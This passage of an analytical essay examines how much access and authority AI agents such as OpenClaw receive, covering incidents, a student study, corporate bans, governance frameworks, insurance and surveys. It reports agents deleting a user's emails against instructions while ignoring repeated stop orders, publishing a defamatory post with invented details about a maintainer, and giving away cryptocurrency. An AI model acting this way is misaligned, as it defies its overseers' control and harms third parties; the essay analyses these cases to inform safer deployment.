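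OpenClaw is also designed to act without waiting for a request, based on what it knows about the user's life and wishes (Krebs on Security, 2026). Ben Seri, cofounder of the security company Zafran, told Fortune (2026) that "the only rule is that it has no rules." Used this way, OpenClaw has all three properties that Meta's Rule of Two forbids an unsupervised agent to combine.

Some users also let it handle money. Landymore reports in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* that an OpenAI researcher said he lost $450,000 when an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet gave all its tokens to a stranger who begged for them. An enforced spending cap would have limited the loss.

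On March 2, 2026, OpenClaw had 247,000 stars on GitHub, a site where developers share code. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports that it had more than 370,000 by July. A star is more like a bookmark than an installation, so these figures measure interest in OpenClaw, not how many people use it.

### Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had used OpenClaw for weeks on what she called a "toy inbox." In late February 2026, she asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to," but the agent started deleting mail.

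Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, but it kept running commands, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue could not stop it from her phone. She wrote that she "had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," and ended the agent's processes there. The agent later reported that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails. Many mail services keep trashed messages for a while, so Yue may have been able to recover some of them.

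Yue's explanation is *compaction*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history of a long session approaches that limit, the agent's software replaces older parts with a shorter version. Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that her original instruction got lost. The agent would then still have had the task of clearing the inbox, but not the instruction to wait for her approval.

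The compaction explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Before the incident, Yue had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's configuration files. In a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wrote that she might have missed something and had not worked that part out. Compaction also doesn't easily explain why the agent ignored orders to stop that were only minutes old. OpenClaw may not have passed them to the model until the run had finished.

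When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it said yes and admitted violating it. This is only weak evidence that compaction hadn't removed the instruction, because her question would have reminded the agent of it. The agent added that it had saved a hard rule to its memory to get explicit approval first, but that rule, like her instruction, was stated rather than enforced. Models in DelegationBench almost always followed explicit rules, but those rules were in their context when they decided. A credential that let the agent read mail but not delete it would have protected the inbox even if the instruction had disappeared.

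Yue gave the agent broad access and tried to withhold authority with only an instruction. She had widened its access because it had handled unimportant mail well. She wrote that this had gained her trust, and called her decision a "rookie mistake." That first inbox was apparently too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of good results there were little evidence of how the agent would handle her real inbox. Connecting the real inbox raised both *p* and *H*.

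### An attack on a software maintainer

In the same month, an agent built on OpenClaw harmed someone who had never used it. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. He rejected a code change from the agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, because matplotlib's maintainers require a human who understands any new code to be involved in submitting it. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then researched him online and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, based partly on invented details.

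The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to the operator's account, which Shambaugh quotes in a follow-up post, the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me." The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI.

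Unlike Yue, the operator had narrowed the agent's access. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so that it could not leak the operator's personal data, and it worked with almost no supervision. This resembles the exchange of access for authority, although the operator did not say that the isolation was a reason for giving the agent so much freedom. The isolation protected only the operator. The agent could still publish on the open internet, which was all the access it needed to attack Shambaugh. An operator who considers only their own losses will leave strangers' losses out of *H*, and may give an agent far more authority than is safe for other people.

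Shambaugh could not stop the agent himself, and Rathbun's operator kept it running for six days after the attack. No company can shut down all OpenClaw agents, because they run on private computers with a mixture of commercial and open models. Wang and colleagues conclude from the incidents they studied that what people can stop or undo depends on how an agent is deployed as well as on the model.

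### Which tasks students trusted it with

Pochampally and colleagues studied how people new to such agents divide their trust. They selected 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech from 64 students who answered a screening survey. None of the 20 had used OpenClaw. Each completed five tasks with it in a session of about 45 minutes, using invented documents and a test email account, and rated it from 1 to 5 after every task. These are the average ratings:

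| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Identify the right file to submit as an assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected that the agent sent the email without asking, even though sending it was part of the task. One student who had told the agent to send the email wrote that there should be a guardrail against sending it before a person had reviewed it. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

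Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students withheld trust because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else, not because the stakes were high. They designed the assignment task to have the highest stakes, but it did not produce the same reaction. However, the agent only had to identify a file in that task, and the student could check the answer before submitting anything. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways. The email task also received the lowest success rating, so poorer work may explain some of the lost trust. Every student did the tasks in the same order, and this version of OpenClaw sent emails without showing a preview.

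The agent had access to the same kinds of tools throughout, so the students were reacting to how it used them. They wanted to grant authority by type of action. As safeguards, 15 chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts, both of which bring back human review of the agent's actions. They might not want those prompts for long, since many experienced Claude Code users turned theirs off.

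The students also cared about access. On average, they agreed that they would be comfortable using the agent only in a sandbox or a low-risk setting (4.00 out of 5) and that they were hesitant to connect real personal accounts (3.85). None ruled out using it, though nine would limit it to low-risk personal tasks. Narrower access might make such users more willing to use an agent. But the study did not include an agent with narrow access, such as one that could email only one approved person, so it can't show whether students would let that agent send emails without asking.

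### Bans at work

Employers began to react in January 2026. Jason Grad, who runs a startup, told its 20 employees to keep the agent off company hardware and away from work-linked accounts because it was "unvetted and high-risk." A Meta executive told his team to keep it off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs. Both warnings come from a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*.

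An AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) describes a company-wide ban at Meta over fears of privacy breaches and unpredictable behavior. The executive's warning to one team doesn't establish a ban across the whole company. The summary also mentions software flaws that could let attackers bypass the agent's login or insert malicious text into its logs.

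In March, China's government moved to restrict OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing risks such as data leaks and unauthorized deletion. Meanwhile, local governments in several Chinese technology and manufacturing centers announced support for businesses built around it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May the company was testing its own desktop product based on it.

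These bans removed the agent's access to an organization's systems without giving it any authority in return. Employees could still use it at home with their own accounts, as Yue did.

### Versions for business

Lin (2026) writes in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that by late September, most IT departments banned agents like OpenClaw by default and few organizations had deployed them. Lin gives no figures, and has a reason to present the bans as a problem, since the article announces the project's own version for companies. But the claim is also an admission that OpenClaw had made little progress in business after nearly a year.

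OpenClaw Enterprise is free, and companies run it on their own infrastructure. It began at OpenAI, which donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation, and Red Hat and Nvidia have helped develop it. It separates trusted from untrusted work, runs agents in sandboxes, lets companies set detailed permissions and uses a model to review what agents do. Lin lists no permissions that it removes by default, and says the aim is to deploy powerful agents "without nerfing their capabilities." Its design is closer to Claude Code's combination of screening and enforced limits than to a narrow agent.

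One of the pilots shows why companies may be reluctant to narrow such an agent's access. OpenAI already runs OpenClaw agents with full access to its codebases and plugins. One of its engineers praises an agent that reads fault reports in chat channels, uses code and logs to find the cause, and can write a fix and merge it into the product. As with the meal plan, the agent is useful because it works across several systems. The engineer does not say whether anyone approves the changes before they are merged.

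Other products emphasize isolation more. NanoClaw runs its agents in containers, which can keep them away from the rest of the computer. Nvidia has a business version called NemoClaw, which *Why Nvidia's NemoClaw signals the true enterprise agent era* (Chaudhary, 2026) connects with a "guardrail mandate."

There is little sign yet that restricted versions have kept many users. The only companies Lin names as piloting OpenClaw Enterprise are OpenAI, where it began, and Red Hat, which helps build it. Lin considered it suitable for internal pilots and expected the first full release by the end of 2026. In November, *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams* (Perry, 2026) still described the agent as very useful but a major security challenge.

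Interest in the unrestricted version of OpenClaw survived the bans and Yue's widely reported accident, and its GitHub stars rose by about half between March and July. Most individuals had no reason to limit the agent's access in exchange for giving it more authority, because OpenClaw could have both and was more useful that way. Lin reports that organizations want stronger security and governance before they fully adopt agents, but they have not yet shown how much authority they would grant in return. OpenClaw 2.0, released on August 30, was easier to install but still left the sandbox off by default.

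## What companies ask for and what they buy

Most people who installed OpenClaw had nobody to tell them how much access to give it. Companies have security departments, insurers and a growing body of guidance on limiting agents. If general agents are valuable enough to undermine the trade of narrower access for greater authority, we would expect companies to grant far more access than this guidance allows, and to benefit from it.

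### Rules for buyers

Six cyber agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States give the strictest advice. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which they wrote together, they tell organizations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also say that a person should approve any high-impact action in advance, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions are high-impact.

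The agencies recommend deploying agents in phases, "with progressively increasing access and autonomy." Access and authority therefore grow together as the organization learns how the agent behaves, and shrink together after a failure. The exchange would instead narrow access to allow greater authority. The agencies leave some room for this, because an agent that can take only low-impact actions doesn't need advance approval for any of them.

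OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, limits authority separately from access. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced its first list for agents in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The list is accompanied by a principle of "least agency," which, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, means granting an agent only the minimum autonomy it requires for safe, bounded tasks. Under this rule, narrowing an agent's access does not justify giving it more authority. On a strict reading, no refund agent requires the authority to issue refunds alone, because a person could always approve each one.

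The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), comes closer to the exchange of narrower access for greater authority. It separates an agent's "action-space," roughly its breadth, from its autonomy. It lists the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions as factors in how bad a failure would be, and autonomy as a factor in how likely one is. Severity and likelihood here are close to *H* and *p* in the opening calculation. IMDA prefers limits that software imposes, and advises adding monitoring or human review where the limits are less reliable. This implies that reliable limits should reduce the need for review, although IMDA does not say so outright. The framework also lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but elsewhere describes an arrangement in which only payments above a set amount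 need it.

The framework includes companies' accounts of their own practice. Dayos, which sells software for automating office work, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. It scored each type of request by the severity of a mistake, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

| Type of request | Share of requests | What the agent may do |
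|---|---|---|
| Password resets, access requests, status questions | 60% | Resolve the request with the employee who made it, subject to biweekly audits of a sample |
| Accounting-code updates, failed connections between systems | 30% | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| Live deployments, security changes, changes to permissions | 10% | Nothing |

Dayos grants authority by type of action, which is how the students who tried OpenClaw wanted to grant it. The first tier is riskier than it looks because it includes access requests, which Dayos treats as fully reversible. Someone wrongly given access to a confidential file can copy it before the next audit.

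The drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels, based partly on their permissions and the data they can see. Agents at the lower levels go through a lighter approval process before deployment. Narrower access therefore gets an agent into service faster, which is different from letting it act without review once deployed. When IMDA published the account, MSD was still building software to enforce its policies on agents at the highest levels as they run, and would allow more autonomy only after that software was in place. The exchange requires this order because the greater authority depends on the enforced limit.

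### Certificates and insurance

AIUC-1, a standard for certifying agents, comes closest to making the exchange a rule. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for agents, wrote it. One of its controls, in a copy published by LatticeFlow AI, limits an agent's data access to information relevant to the task. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the international Financial Stability Board, applies the standard to a hypothetical agent that might issue an unauthorized refund. The company seeking certification would show that the agent can use only approved tools, that software limits the rate or size of its transactions, and that each tool use is recorded. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval of sensitive actions is an optional "supplemental control", so a refund agent could apparently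 pass with enforced limits and no reviewer.

AIUC also recommended to the Board that a change to an agent's permissions, transaction authority or approval thresholds trigger a new assessment of whatever the change affects. That would address scope creep, because someone would have to reconsider the original approval before the agent used its wider access.

Insurers could reward narrow access with lower premiums. In the opening calculation, errors cost an average of $25 per action with broad access and $1 with narrow access. An insurer that covered these losses and could verify an agent's permissions would have to charge about $24 more per action for the broad agent, whereas the assumed cost of maintaining the narrow agent's boundary was only $0.40.

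Some insurers have instead begun to exclude AI from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, introduced a generative AI exclusion for commercial general liability policies in January 2026, according to the law firm Fenwick. The law firm Jones Day (2026) warned in April that businesses could lose existing cover at their next renewal, while insurers tried to sell them separate AI policies. An exclusion based only on the technology applies equally to an agent with a $50 spending cap and one with an administrator's password, so it gives a company no reason to restrict either.

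AIUC ties insurance cover to an agent's permissions indirectly, through its certificate. Its founder, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that certified systems could get better insurance terms, as cars with airbags do. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, has since introduced an insurance policy, and agents certified under AIUC-1 are eligible for it, according to AiNews. Certification also involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks, so cover depends on how the agent behaves as well as on what it can access.

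The value of such a certificate depends on who tests the agent and what they test. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders answer that AIUC itself would bear the losses on certified agents. Zeltser also notes that the standard does not define an agent, so a vendor decides which agent and which connected tools to submit. A buyer could see a certificate for a narrow configuration and then install a broader one.

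Even an honest audit could miss access that nobody meant to grant, as in the PocketOS case cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* To set a premium that reflects the real risk, an insurer would have to inspect everything the agent can reach, not just the credentials the company issued to it.

Ordinary contracts can also divide responsibility. IMDA advises companies that buy agents to settle security and data protection in the contract, and to ask suppliers for limited-scope access keys. If a supplier can't provide such controls, IMDA advises the company to consider another product or keep the agent away from sensitive data. The second option narrows the agent's access without giving it more authority.

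### What companies grant

Companies appear to grant AI systems much more access than the guidance allows. For Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), a research firm interviewed 205 people by telephone in December 2025. All were responsible for infrastructure security at organizations with at least 500 employees. Seventy percent said their AI systems had more access than a person doing the same task would get, including 19% who said significantly more. Teleport, which commissioned the survey, sells software for controlling access. The survey also covered AI used for searching internal documents and detecting faults, so not every system in it was an agent.

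Teleport reports an incident rate of 76% for organizations with over-privileged AI and 17% for those with least-privileged AI. These rates probably include suspected incidents. Across the whole sample, 35% of organizations had confirmed an AI-related incident and another 24% suspected one, or 59% in total. If the 76% rate applies to the 70% of organizations with excess access and the 17% rate to the other 30%, the overall rate would be 58%, close to the 59% total and far above the 35% with confirmed incidents.

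The lower rate also comes from only about 60 organizations (30% of the sample), roughly 10 of which reported an incident. Allowing for chance alone, the true rate for similar organizations could be anywhere from about 10% to 28%, still well below 76%.

A larger problem is that the survey compares organizations that differ in many ways. Teleport found that other characteristics also went with higher incident rates:

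| Groups compared | Rate in the first group | Rate in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| Over-privileged AI and least-privileged AI | 76% | 17% |
| Confident in their AI deployment and not confident or neutral | 72% | 33% |
| High and low reliance on long-lived passwords and keys | 67% | 47% |

Companies that use AI heavily may be more confident in it, grant it more access and have more incidents simply because they use it more. That is a more plausible explanation of the second row than confidence itself doubling a company's incidents. Suppose that 85% of heavy users and 15% of light users have incidents, whatever access they grant. If heavy users make up 80% of the over-privileged group and 30% of the other group, the groups' incident rates would be 71% and 36%. Heavy use alone would then produce a gap of 35 percentage points, compared with the 59 that Teleport found.

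Hindsight could widen the gap further, since a security chief who has just dealt with an incident is more likely to call the system's access excessive. The survey therefore shows a correlation at best. The blocked attempts to use Drift's token against Okta are better evidence that narrow limits prevent losses.

In 43% of the surveyed organizations, AI changed infrastructure at least monthly without human oversight. Only 30% reported no excess access, so at least 13% of all organizations, and possibly as many as 43%, must have given AI both excess access and the freedom to make changes alone. These organizations did not make narrow access a condition of giving AI authority.

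Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), produced with the security vendor Cyera, measured permission use instead of surveying people about it. Across 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions, it finds that workers used 4% of their permissions over 90 days. That works out to about 60 of 1,500 permissions for the average worker. The data appear to come from applications run by Oso's customers, and both companies sell products for controlling what agents can access.

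Oso counts a permission as one kind of action on one kind of resource. Someone who can view 500 sales records and opens one of them has used the whole permission, so the 4% is not the share of available records that workers open. By a separate measure, workers accessed 9% of the sensitive data they could reach. An unused permission may also be necessary. An accountant who closes the books once a year would not use that permission in most 90-day periods, and an engineer may need emergency access even if no emergency occurs.

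The study measured the permissions that workers leave unused but did not observe agents inheriting them. As evidence that agents inherit them, Oso cites a finding by the security company CyberArk that 45% of enterprises apply the same privileged access controls to agents as to people. This could mean that agents receive employees' permissions, or only that they go through the same checks. An agent that logs in as an employee gets all 1,500 of that employee's permissions. If its job needs only 60, an attacker could use the other 1,440, or the agent could use them by mistake.

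Technical records can give a much lower figure than Teleport's 70%, depending on what is counted. Tenable, another security vendor, found in data from its own cloud security product that 18% of organizations had over-privileged roles that Amazon's AI services could assume. That figure covers only Amazon's cloud and includes roles that an AI service could assume but may not have, so it does not contradict the survey.

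### General products and single jobs

Sales of general agents can't show whether buyers have abandoned narrow access. Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Frontier, both introduced in early 2026, are general products for many kinds of work. Microsoft's Agent 365 instead helps companies track and control their agents, so spending on "agent platforms" includes spending on tools for limiting agents.

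Dayos replaced its subscription to ServiceNow, a widely used system for handling IT requests, with its own agent in 45 days. It reports saving $121,000 a year in license fees, but that figure excludes the cost of running the agent, and Dayos sells the platform it used. The platform works on top of business software from Oracle, SAP, Workday, NetSuite and Microsoft. A customer that replaces several specialized products with it has fewer suppliers but must connect one platform to many systems. Dayos still divided its agent's authority into tiers, so consolidation did not require giving the agent unrestricted authority.

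MSD did the opposite with agents built into the software it buys. By default, each can work only within its own supplier's systems, because the supplier may not have tested it anywhere else. This means the agents can't do some work that spans products, but MSD, which has 75,000 employees, evidently prefers that to letting every supplier's agent move through all its data. MSD and Dayos may not be typical buyers, though, because companies that contribute to a government framework are likely to be more careful than most.

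Narrow jobs are also easier to charge for by result. Doctronic charges for each prescription renewal and Medicare has paid for each automated eye test, because buyer and seller can agree on when the job is done. That is harder to agree on for a request to "help the sales team". Payment by result gives a supplier a strong reason to seek more authority for its agent, since every case that goes to a person costs the supplier money. It can also lead the supplier to seek wider access if the agent leaves jobs unfinished for lack of information. Unless the contract makes the supplier pay for mistakes, the buyer pays for any that result from the added authority or access.

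### Branwen and Drexler

The economic argument over general agents began long before these products. In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen compared agents with "tool AIs", which only provide information or advice and leave any action to people. Branwen argued that companies using only tool AIs would fall behind competitors that used agents, for two reasons. An agent can act at once, while a tool has to wait for a person, who is slower and more expensive. An agent should also become more capable, because it can learn which data to gather, which calculations to run and which outside resources to consult.

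Branwen's first reason concerns authority and has little bearing on how broad an agent's access should be. A refund agent with a $50 cap gains as much speed from acting alone as an agent with broader access would, and narrowing its access in return for that authority reduces the risk. The second reason does favor wider access, at least for reading, because an agent that chooses its own information needs sources to choose from.

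Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a large set of AI services, each with a bounded task, could together do everything a single general agent could. The set would include services that develop new services, so it could expand to meet new needs. On this view, a customer gets general capability from the whole set, and no single service needs broad access or goals of its own.

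Flight check-in illustrates the difference between the two positions. Drexler's approach would use a separate service for each step. The service that finds the booking needs to pass on only a name and a booking code, so the service that fills in the airline's form doesn't need access to the inbox. But somebody has to define what each service may pass to the next, and an unexpected question from the airline can stop the process, whereas a general agent can go back to the inbox and look for the answer. Failures also compound, so a job with four handoffs succeeds 92% of the time if each handoff works 98% of the time, but only 66% of the time if each works 90% of the time.

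Each argument can hold for a different kind of work. Repetitive jobs have predictable handoffs, which are worth defining once for thousands of cases. Personal errands and unfamiliar software faults vary too much for that. As Parisel argued, narrow agents can also be powerful in combination. The service that coordinates them may end up with much of the power of the general agent it was supposed to replace.

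### Three pressures, two of which widen access

Companies want generality for three separate reasons. The first is that they can buy, test and update one capable general model more easily than twenty specialized ones. Using one model does not require giving agents broader access, because each agent that runs on it can still have its own credentials.

Companies also want agents to do work that crosses systems. Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent permission to read, then wants it to fix the problems it finds, so the team grants wider access than it intended and moves on. Microsoft also warns that access to email, files, support tickets and code may look low-risk in each system, but the combination lets an agent take actions that nobody authorized as a whole. The extra access is useful in these cases, so a company that removed it would lose some of the work the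 agent does.

Finally, companies leave agents with extra access that brings no benefit, because maintaining permissions takes work. Microsoft says that teams grant broad administrator roles to get a pilot working and never return to narrow them. In a vendor survey by Sophos, only 34% of organizations regularly audited or changed the credentials of service accounts and other non-human identities. The joint guidance from the six cyber agencies describes a hypothetical purchasing agent whose owners check its permissions only when they first deploy it, and attackers later use its access to change contracts and approve payments.

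Records of how agents use their access could distinguish between these last two pressures. If agents have wide access because they work across systems, they should regularly use most of it. If the cause is labor, most of it should go unused. Oso's figure of 96% points to labor, but it describes human workers. Teleport's survey also points to labor, because respondents compared an agent's access with that of a person doing the same task, so a wider job should not explain the difference. An agent may still need somewhat more access than a person, since a person who lacks a file can ask a colleague for it.

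Whether the value of generality undermines the exchange depends on whether companies keep access broad mainly because they need it or because nobody has time to narrow it. Companies that need broad access have to choose between usefulness and safety, but those that only lack the time could have both if narrowing access took less work.

### Whether software can do the narrowing

Automatic, task-by-task permissions could relieve both pressures. In the opening calculation, a narrow agent nets 4*s* − 0.40 dollars per action, where *s* is the share of work within its scope and $0.40 is upkeep. Progent, which rewrites an agent's permissions during a task, would need about $0.12 of human approval per action at the rate its developers measured. Adding an assumed $0.05 for the model that writes the rules brings upkeep to $0.17. At *s* = 60%, the agent would then net $2.23 instead of $2.00.

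The larger gain would come from fitting more work within the agent's limits. If permissions that change with the task raised *s* to 80%, the agent would net $3.03, compared with the $2.20 that the broad agent earned with accurate screening. This assumes that an error still costs no more than $200 when the permissions change, which is reasonable if the agent gives up each permission after using it, but not if permissions accumulate.

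By these estimates, the overhead of automatic permissions is already low enough for agents with well-defined tools. But the estimates come from benchmarks, and most companies lack the systems to use automatic permissions. IMDA notes that current identity systems don't work well when an agent acts for several people or creates other agents. Only 3% of the organizations in Teleport's survey had automated controls that could stop an AI system while it was running. Microsoft recommends the simpler measure of giving an agent few permissions by default and lending it more for a single workflow. It warns that temporary access becomes permanent in practice unless it expires automatically.

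Noyan proposes a system that caps the permissions for each role, uses a classifier to judge what the current task needs, and bans dangerous combinations of permissions. The proposal includes test data but no results showing how well this combination works. The system can also record requests that do not fit the task without blocking them. A company could use that record to learn how much of an agent's access the work requires before deciding what to remove.
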